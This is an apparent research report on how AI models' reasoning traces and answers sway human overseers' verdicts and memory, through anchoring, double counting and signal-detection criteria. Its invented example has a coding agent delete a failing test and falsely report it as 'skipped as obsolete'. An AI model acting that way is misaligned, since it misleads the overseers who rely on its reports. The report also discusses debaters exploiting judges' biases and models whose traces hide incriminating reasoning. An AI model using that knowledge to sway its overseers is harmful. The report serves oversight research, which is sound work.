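# How reading a model's reasoning distorts overseers' independent judgment and memory

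## What overseers read, and why it might affect them

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people called overseers judge whether what an AI system produced or did is correct and acceptable. Depending on the setting, they are usually called raters, evaluators, auditors or judges. Most advanced language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers often see those steps, or arguments that models wrote about the evidence, alongside the evidence itself. Such text can help an overseer find a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden. It may also affect the overseer, since research on eyewitnesses and on numerical estimates suggests that reading someone else's account of a matter may change how people later judge and remember that matter. Researchers have only partly tested whether this happens to people who check AI systems.

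### Who checks AI systems, and for what

Much of the checking happens during training. Raters compare a model's outputs or judge whether one is acceptable, and the developer trains the model on those judgments. The raters' mistakes affect the model's later outputs, because it learns whatever they reward, including errors that looked right to them.

Other overseers check agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to review its internal coding agents' reasoning and tool use after each session and pass suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Safety reviews of new models also call for human judgment. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it assessed that model. In *AI alignment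 is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human judgment as critical at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing agents while they work. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision. The two that matter most for reading a model's reasoning are that judgment is biased and sensitive to context, and that overseers can verify only as much as their expertise allows.

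Companies also use other models to check work, since generative systems produce it far faster than people can review it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes. But safety frameworks and regulations still require human oversight, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out in arguing against the view that better-aligned models will make it unnecessary. In this report, "overseer" means a person. Findings about how one model judges another apply to human judgment only by analogy, and hardly at all to human memory.

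### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Some work is too hard for an overseer to check. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human supervision, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, by reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people make reliably. For instance, a rater might get help from an assistant model or judge a dispute between two strong models.

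The second of these methods is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates it with a question about where to go on holiday, with one debater proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no reply. The judge, who may know little about either place, picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the hope is that this makes honesty the most convincing strategy.

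In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, without an opponent, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Comparing consultancy with debate can show how much the opponent contributes.

### Traces and summaries

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. The model writes it to reach that answer and, unlike a debater, does not address it to a judge. In a typical trace, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result and may abandon the approach.

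Many overseers never see that text and instead see a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that the company's programming interface never returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. A different model writes the summary, and many recent models return the summary only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. Outside evaluators with special access can get raw traces, as METR did, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights.

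Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, order what an observer can see by its distance from the model's computation: internal activations, then the raw trace, then the processed trace, then the explanation in a finished report or interface. A summary may lose the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that could have helped a reader gauge the model's confidence. It may also add coherence that the trace lacked or claims that the trace doesn't support. The final explanation may be written even more for clarity or persuasion. Li and colleagues argue that these changes can occur but leave measuring them to later work, since their experiments used activations and raw traces. Still, an overseer who reads a summary is reading one model's account of another model's reasoning, and both the account and the reasoning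 are at some distance from the evidence.

### Why show reasoning at all

One practical reason overseers read a model's reasoning is that they often cannot redo its work. A coding agent may finish in an hour what would take a skilled person a day, and a reviewer who repeated the task would lose the time saved. Reading the reasoning takes less time, and it may reveal the step where something went wrong or include an explicit plan to cut corners. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes such reading as a key tool for oversight.

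Reasoning traces have known limits as an oversight tool, apart from any effect on the reader. The same paper reports that correct answers often come with invalid traces. Li and colleagues distinguish whether a trace is visible, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a problem; evidence for one does not establish the others. Newer models' traces may also reveal less. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

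Reasoning traces can also be hard to read. Participants in the user study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were too long, repetitive and badly structured, and some lost track when a model corrected itself or jumped between steps. Some started with the plan, others went to the key assumptions or results, and one watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Two reviewers may therefore focus on quite different parts of the same trace. Several participants also checked steps with a web search or against what they already knew.

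The errors overseers meet may also be hard to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these reduce scepticism. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that when training rewards work that passes review, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Both arguments apply even if the model does not intend to deceive. Training on human approval selects for text that people approve of, which can include plausible explanations of wrong results.

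### An invented example

In this invented example, a reviewer reads the log of a coding agent that had to fix a bug. According to the log, the agent ran the project's tests, one failed, the agent deleted it, and the remaining tests all passed on the next run. The agent then told its user that the bug was gone and all tests passed. The reviewer also sees the agent's reasoning, where the agent wrote that the test was "skipped as obsolete". The reviewer must decide whether the agent's report is honest. A week later, a colleague asks the reviewer about the log.

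The three quoted words differ from the log in two places. A skipped test stays in the code with an instruction not to run it, and the test results normally list it as skipped, whereas a deleted test disappears. An obsolete test checks for behaviour that the software should no longer have, but the log records only that the test failed, which could equally mean that the bug was still there. The agent may have been right about the test, in which case its reasoning gave the reviewer a useful lead that still needed checking against the code.

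The worry about reading breaks down into four claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Reading shifts the verdict. After reading "skipped as obsolete", the reviewer is readier to call the report honest than the log alone would have made them.
2. Reading changes memory of the evidence. A week later the reviewer recalls a log in which the agent skipped a test, and the deletion has gone.
3. Readers forget which statement came from where. The reviewer remembers the word "obsolete" correctly but believes it stood in the log, as a recorded fact, when it came from the agent's reasoning.
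4. Readers lose track of their own first opinion. On seeing the deletion the reviewer suspected a cover-up. They read the reasoning, accepted the report, and now believe they had found it honest from the start.

Any of these could be true without the others. A reviewer might remember the deletion perfectly but still accept the excuse, so their verdict shifts while their memory stays intact. Another might reject the report but describe the test as skipped a week later. A reviewer who finds the word "skipped" evasive might also reach a harsher verdict than they would have from the log alone.

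Which effect matters most depends on the overseer's job. A rater who supplies training labels gives a verdict within minutes, so what they remember next week makes little difference to the model. Memory matters more in a safety review that runs over weeks, or an inquiry after an incident, because people work partly from what they recall of logs they read earlier. The harm from losing track of one's first opinion is harder to notice, because a reviewer who does not know that the reasoning changed their mind has no reason to ask whether it should have.

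### From a call for social scientists to a research agenda

Irving and Askell raised the question of how human judges affect debate in 2019, when both worked on safety at OpenAI. Most safety research at the time used video games and simple robotics tasks, and they argued that problems on the human side would show up only in realistic conversation about difficult questions. They described debate as an amplifier. Judges who can follow an argument and correct a bias once someone points it out will reach answers they could not have found alone, but judges with strong confirmation bias, who welcome evidence for what they already believe, may reward the debater who exploits that bias. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judges' ability, but they said this was only an intuition and that they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

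Models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played all the parts. The experimenters would need to know the true answer, the false answer would need to be plausible, and the debaters would need to know more than the judge, who would still need some facts to check. In their own informal trials, the honest player usually won a game about the contents of a hidden photograph. But in a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

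Others took up parts of the programme. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher with a background in cognitive science, covered AI assistance for human raters. Irving moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and was its chief scientist by October 2025, according to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. The institute's cognitive science agenda includes a list of problems on systematic human error, which it says was inspired by the 2019 paper. The agenda assumes that raters know less than the model they rate, may have help from weaker AI assistants, and have flaws in their attention, prior beliefs and reasoning. Its questions include whether more time to reflect improves ratings, whether raters ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically, and whether surface features such as tone and confidence help a non-expert tell when to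 trust a model. A second section covers trials of oversight protocols with human participants. It mentions earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaw was hard to find. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, published the same text as a call for proposals.

Raters' random errors tend to cancel over many judgments, but if their errors are systematic, all in the same direction, more judgments only make the wrong answer look firmer. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models this mathematically. It treats the person as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X to a probability distribution over the possible answers Y. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones.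 The limit may not hold for questions chosen in other ways. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, debaters who have learned to win might steer every dispute into that 1%, and the judge could then be wrong almost every time. The proposed remedy, which still depends on choosing the right μ, lets the opposing debater overwrite the person's answers on up to a fraction ε of the questions, so that a claim wins only if its argument survives the changes.

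The institute wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, and the first of the four claims is directly relevant to this. If reading an argument shifts people's verdicts, their answers depend on what they read beforehand as well as on the question. Their error rate on questions presented alone would then be a poor guide to their error rate after reading a persuasive trace. UK AISI lists a related design problem as open, namely how people should rule on part of a dispute when training calls on them to do so.

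Some of the relevant psychology is old. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues have begun to reanalyse oversight experiments with evaluators' biases in mind. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists anchoring, the pull of a value seen first on a later estimate, among the distortions that contaminate human feedback. It also notes that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. Memory has received even less attention. Neither the seven questions about judges in the 2019 paper nor the institute's two headings on human error and human trials cover what overseers later remember, so the case for the other three claims has to begin with research on witnesses and on people's recall of their own choices.

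## What independent judgment is, and how to tell distortion from learning

An overseer's independent judgment is the verdict they reach from the evidence without seeing the model's answer or reasoning. In the invented coding case, it is what the reviewer would conclude from the log alone, before reading the words "skipped as obsolete". This verdict is independent of the model on that case, but not necessarily of other overseers' verdicts. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information, so their errors can coincide.

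A changed verdict does not show that reading did any harm. Suppose the reviewer suspected a cover-up, read the word "obsolete", then opened the code and found that the developers had removed the feature the test covered. That reviewer learned something and was right to change their mind. Another reviewer might have dropped the same suspicion because the word sounded competent. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from the verdicts alone. The weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their initial estimate toward the advice as a share of the full distance, doesn't distinguish them either, because it is the same for justified and unjustified moves of the same size.

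Distortion is easier to tell from learning in a reviewer's memory than in their verdicts, because memory can be checked against the log. If the log shows that the agent deleted a test and the reviewer recalls that it skipped the test, the reviewer has misremembered, however good the agent's reasons were.

### Better judgment or more lenient judgment

An experimenter who knows the right answers can tell learning from distortion over many cases by counting how often overseers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without the reasoning. If the reasoning only informs overseers, they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas if it only persuades them, they accept more of both. Often they accept more of both but by different amounts, and then the size of each change matters.

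Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions on noisy evidence, puts the two changes on a common scale. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the overseer with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The overseer accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of right answers that overseers accept, and F the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

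sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and is zero for someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and is positive for a strict overseer and negative for a lenient one. Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread.

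In a hypothetical experiment, one group of overseers judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers from the evidence alone, and a similar group judges the same answers from the evidence and the model's reasoning. The last row of the table shows results calculated from the second group's sensitivity and the first group's criterion.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
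| Evidence alone | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Evidence and reasoning | 90 | 45 | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| Same gain in sensitivity, criterion unchanged | 76 | 24 | 1.41 | 0 |

The readers did learn something, since their sensitivity is higher and their overall accuracy is 72.5% instead of 70%. But they also let through 45 wrong answers instead of 30. With the same gain in sensitivity and no change in the criterion, they would have let through only 24. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the increase in wrong answers let through, which should worry anyone relying on overseers to stop bad outputs.

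### When accepting more is reasonable

A lower criterion is not always a mistake. In this model the best threshold depends on how many of the answers are right and on what each kind of error costs:

best c = (1/d′) × ln [(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)]

If half the answers are right, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is 0 and the readers in the table are too lenient. If nine in ten answers are right and the two errors are still equally bad, the best criterion is about −1.56 and the same readers are too strict. With nine in ten right, the best criterion returns to 0 if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it could plausibly be in a safety review.

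Leniency counts as distortion when neither the model's track record nor the consequences of errors justify it. An overseer has reason to relax after correctly inferring from a trace that the model seldom errs, but not because the prose is fluent. An experimenter can partly separate these two causes by telling both groups, those who read the trace and those who don't, how accurate the model is. Any remaining difference in criterion is then harder to attribute to what readers learned about the model's reliability.

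Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in criterion with no clear change in sensitivity. In their online experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with unaided work, and the drop was largest when they included an explanation. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

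The result applies to overseers only by analogy. In that experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme that was present, not accepting a right answer from the AI, and participants read no reasoning traces. The baseline was also very strict, at about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral but not past it. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but whether it would do harm depends on how serious a false "yes" is.

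People can also be too strict about accepting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first choice, people adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they rejected most of it even though the AI was right more often than they were in these disagreements.

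Berger and colleagues used the same data to simulate another procedure, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person, also without advice, breaks any tie. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.48 and a criterion of about −0.31. They were hardly better than advised people at telling when the AI was right, and most of the gain came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. Four of the datasets had versions in which the AI explained its judgment, but the explanations had no consistent effect on sensitivity or criterion.

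### What independence adds when several people judge

Developers often combine the verdicts of several overseers. Suppose that n people each estimate how likely an answer is to be right, that each estimate has an error with variance s², and that any two people's errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

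The second term shrinks as more overseers join, but the first does not. Five overseers with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to a fifth of s². With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of s², about as much as 1.7 independent overseers would. Even an unlimited number of overseers with that correlation would reduce the variance only as much as two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, give the general principle that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

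The loss can be large, at least among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost always have been right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models on another task were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

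Human overseers who all read the same trace could end up in a similar position, even without talking to each other, because they are all exposed to any mistake in it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the same point about forecasters who privately consult the same AI system as an authority. Their agreement may then look like independent confirmation. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) proposes recording people's initial judgments and when they see the AI's, since final verdicts alone may not reveal whether people copied a mistake or had each already made it.

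This cost has to be weighed against what overseers learn from reading. If five overseers' errors are uncorrelated before they read a trace and correlated at 0.5 afterwards, reading would have to cut each person's error variance to a third to keep their average as accurate as before. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.2, a cut to 60% would be enough, because the group had less independence to lose.

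Help from an AI can make people's errors more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group had AI predictions for the first 15 cases and worked unaided on the next 15. On those later cases, its score for shared errors was 18.4, compared with 31.9 for a group that never had the predictions, and its collective accuracy was 0.958, compared with 0.874. This is unusually good evidence of learning, because the group had no AI answers to follow on the later cases. The AI gave predictions, though, and a persuasive argument might affect people differently.

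### Counting the same evidence twice

A single overseer can make a related mistake by treating two things from the model as separate evidence. Suppose the log alone leaves the reviewer with odds of 1 to 3 (25%) that the agent's report is honest, and that an honest agent would call the test obsolete 80% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time. The statement is twice as likely if the report is honest, so by Bayes' rule the reviewer should double the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%.

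The reviewer then reads a summary of the reasoning, which repeats that the test was obsolete, doubles the odds again to 4 to 3, or 57%, and accepts the report. But the summary would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. The update should depend on how much likelier the summary is under honesty than under dishonesty, *given that the reasoning already contains the claim*. Here it is equally likely under both, so the odds should have stayed at 2 to 3. Barnett, a philosopher, argues for the same rule among experts: if their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is only as strong evidence as one of them holding it.

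Double counting is harder to notice when the agent's reasoning has shaped the overseer's own impressions. A reviewer who reads the reasoning before the log may feel that the test looked outdated, then count the agent's opinion as support for that feeling, even though the feeling came from the agent. Giving weight to the model's reputation can also count the same evidence twice. *Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the idea of screening off, where knowing one fact makes another irrelevant. An overseer who has checked every step of an argument learns nothing more about whether it is correct from knowing that its author is usually right. Real overseers check only some of the steps, so the model's track record still deserves some weight.

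Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of double counting among professionals. In their experiment 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities for each condition. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update:

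log odds after seeing the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from one's own reading

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and works out the AI's likelihood ratio given what they have already seen. The model fitted the radiologists' behaviour best with b smaller than d, meaning they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In this model, people whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, but those who ignore the overlap can do worse. An overseer who reads a trace before looking at the evidence probably has more overlap to allow for than the radiologists, who saw only numbers, because the trace can shape what the overseer notices.

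### Whether there was a judgment to distort

One objection is that people often have no judgment for the reasoning to distort, because they make one up when asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or gave different answers when the wording changed. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their earlier choice has been replaced, also supports the objection.

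Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. They paired similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, which contains ratings of model responses, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

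The instability also affected the aggregate ratings. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These errors leaned towards permissiveness, so we can't assume they cancel out.

The PluriHarms result comes from seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed enough in meaning that one prompt deserved a higher score. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content inconsistently. They attributed 57% to the absence of any real attitude, 32% to preferences constructed on the spot, 9% to faults in the measurement and 2% to genuine but unsettled preferences. Because the sample contains only inconsistent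 ratings, these percentages are not estimates for ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better than another.

The objection is strongest for taste and values. One person in PRISM gave 87 and later 54 to a model's neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, and there is no answer key to show which score was wrong. Without right and wrong answers, researchers can't calculate a hit rate or false-acceptance rate, so they can't use the signal detection test. They can still test whether reading a model's argument shifts different people's ratings in the same direction, or whether a rater gives the same score a month later. Either result would be useful, but neither would show that the argument had displaced a truer preference.

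The objection is much weaker for checkable facts, because whether the agent deleted the test does not depend on what the reviewer thought beforehand. The test for distortion does not require a prior opinion either, since it compares people who read the reasoning with similar people who did not. However, people can lack the ability to judge. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Their independent judgments were hardly worth protecting, and they would have done better to follow the AI more often.

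Many oversight tasks mix the two kinds of question. Whether the agent deleted a test and whether the bug remains are questions of fact. Whether "skipped as obsolete" was an acceptable way to describe the deletion depends partly on how much candour the reviewer expects from an agent, which they may never have considered. If the reviewer records each answer separately, a researcher can check the factual ones against the log, even if the reviewer formed the last one on the spot.

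## Anchoring on the model's answer

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning nearly always learns its answer too, and the answer alone may shift their verdict. This could happen through anchoring, in which a value seen first pulls a later estimate toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched the spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

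Participants in the experiment had every reason to think the number was random, so they couldn't have learned anything from it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, calls this a nice feature of the experiment. A model's answer usually does contain information, which makes it much harder to say how much of its influence is a mistake.

### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value, but stop too soon. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* adds that adjusting takes effort, and cites an experiment in which mentally depleted participants adjusted less. If this is right, overseers who see the model's answer first will stay closest to it when tired or rushed, and having more time should help them move further from it.

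Another explanation is selective recall. According to *Anchoring Revisited*, people asked whether Germany's mean temperature is above or below 20°C test the idea that it is 20°C, and so recall facts that fit it. In the same way, an overseer who has just read that a report is honest would search the log for signs of honesty. With more time, the overseer might only find more of them, and would probably do better to ask what a dishonest report would have looked like.

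A third possibility is that the anchor changes how people use the response scale. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes people who judged a raccoon's weight and then estimated a giraffe's. The first judgment affected the second if both were in pounds, but not if people had rated the raccoon on a seven-point scale. On this view, a rater who sees that a model gave itself 9 out of 10 might give the work 8 instead of 6 without thinking it any better. The effect should disappear if the rater lists defects or answers yes or no instead. The changed score could still matter if the developer uses it in training.

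None of these explanations covers every case. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* notes that some studies found no sign of adjustment in the standard task, and that anchoring occurs even when people are told to ignore the anchor. *Perceptual anchoring effects* found that anchors also bias estimates of proportions that people can see. Selective recall does not easily explain this result, because nobody has to retrieve examples from memory. An overseer with the log open similarly has little need to rely on memory, although they can still read the log selectively.

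An answer also seems to influence people more when they see it before the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a study in which people saw an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. Estimates lay 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came last. Without a group that saw no anchor, these figures don't show how much of the remaining error the anchor caused.

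### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Suppose the agent in the invented coding case had also written that it was 90% sure the bug was gone. A reviewer who would have said 30% from the log alone might start at 90%, lower that because of the deleted test, and stop at 60%. This is anchoring, and it could happen even to a reviewer who has a low opinion of the agent.

Automation bias is the assumption that the machine is right. A reviewer with this bias accepts the agent's claim that the test was obsolete without opening the code. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from the bias. People adopt a wrong output without checking it, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

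Confirmation bias favours what the reviewer already believes, so it can push a verdict away from the model's answer as well as towards it. A reviewer who has trusted the agent for months may read the deletion as tidying up, while a colleague who distrusts the agent may read the same line as a cover-up.

An experimenter could separate these biases by varying the agent's stated confidence, its reputation and the reviewer's earlier beliefs one at a time. In practice the concepts overlap, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias.

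Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express the difference between anchoring and confirmation bias mathematically. In their model, a person combines prior belief, evidence and the AI's output by Bayes' rule, but may give any of them too much weight:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (likelihood ratio of the evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^β

An unbiased person has α = β = γ = 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1. Suppose a reviewer's experience puts the odds that the agent is honest at 3 to 1. The log is nine times more likely if the agent is dishonest, and its word "obsolete" is twice as likely if it is honest. The unbiased odds are then 3 × 1/9 × 2, or 2 to 3, a 40% chance of honesty. With β = 2 the chance rises to 57%, the same as if the reviewer had counted the agent's statement twice. With γ = 2 it rises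 to 67%. The model treats the AI's output and the evidence as independent, so even β = 1 may be too high where they overlap.

### Measuring the pull

Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate,

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A reviewer who moves from 30% to 60% after the agent claims 90% gives the advice a weight of (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5. The weight is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the advice, 1 for one who adopts it, negative for one who moves away from it, and above 1 for one who overshoots it. It is undefined if the initial estimate already equals the advice. An average weight of 0.5 may not describe any individual reviewer, since half could have adopted the advice and half ignored it.

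*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Even when an advisor's description suggested low quality, people moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice. They moved 37% of the way when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

The weight of advice also depends on how researchers calculate it. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Weights fitted to forecasts from the same rounds were 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. The method determined whether the company's AI had the least or the most influence, so weights from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them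 in the same way.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied anchoring among 28 people who work in pathology: 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, an estimate that matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to be reliable. They first worked alone, then at least two weeks later saw the same images with predictions from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

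The AI helped on average. Without the countdown the experts' mean error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points, and with it from 15.29 to 12.23. Their final estimates also moved towards the AI's predictions. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with a variant of the weight of advice, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which averaged 0.51. They also fitted a regression that predicted the final estimate from the other two:

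F = constant + 0.55 × I + 0.44 × A

By this measure, the AI's prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. The prediction's coefficient was higher under time pressure (0.48) than without it (0.41), as was the average of the other measure (0.54 versus 0.48). More experienced participants relied on the AI less, while participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

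Anchoring appeared whether the advice was good or bad. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and still 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts could not fully disregard inaccurate predictions.

They also counted how often the AI led experts to move their estimates across a clinical threshold of 25% tumour cells. Of 560 aided estimates, 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice, and 38 (about 7%) changed from right to wrong after incorrect advice. Although the AI reduced the average error, it led to slightly more wrong changes than right ones at the threshold. The rate of wrong changes was the same with and without the countdown, but the mean error in those cases was 27.79 points with it and 19.42 without. Rosbach and colleagues call these cases automation bias, although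 the count doesn't show why people changed their minds. An expert who thought the AI could be wrong but still anchored on its number could have made the same mistake.

All these figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group estimated the images twice without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, and the measure that averaged 0.51 uses absolute distances, so it counts any change as reliance. For example, if an expert ignores a prediction of 60 and their estimate drifts from 40 to either 35 or 45, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.25 or 0.25, which averages to zero, but this measure gives 0.17 or 0.25.

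The regression keeps the direction of each change but has a related problem. The AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate both track the true percentage, so they would correlate even if the expert had never seen the prediction. If the expert's two errors were unrelated and the AI's errors were about as large, the AI's coefficient could approach 0.5 even if the prediction had no influence on the expert. The distortion is probably smaller than that, since experts tend to repeat their own mistakes. This distortion could also explain part of the effect of time pressure, because rushed first estimates were less accurate and so predicted the second estimates less well.

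The display showed example images and detected cells alongside the prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. It also involved no reasoning traces, so its findings apply to overseers of language models only by analogy.

### Whether more time helps

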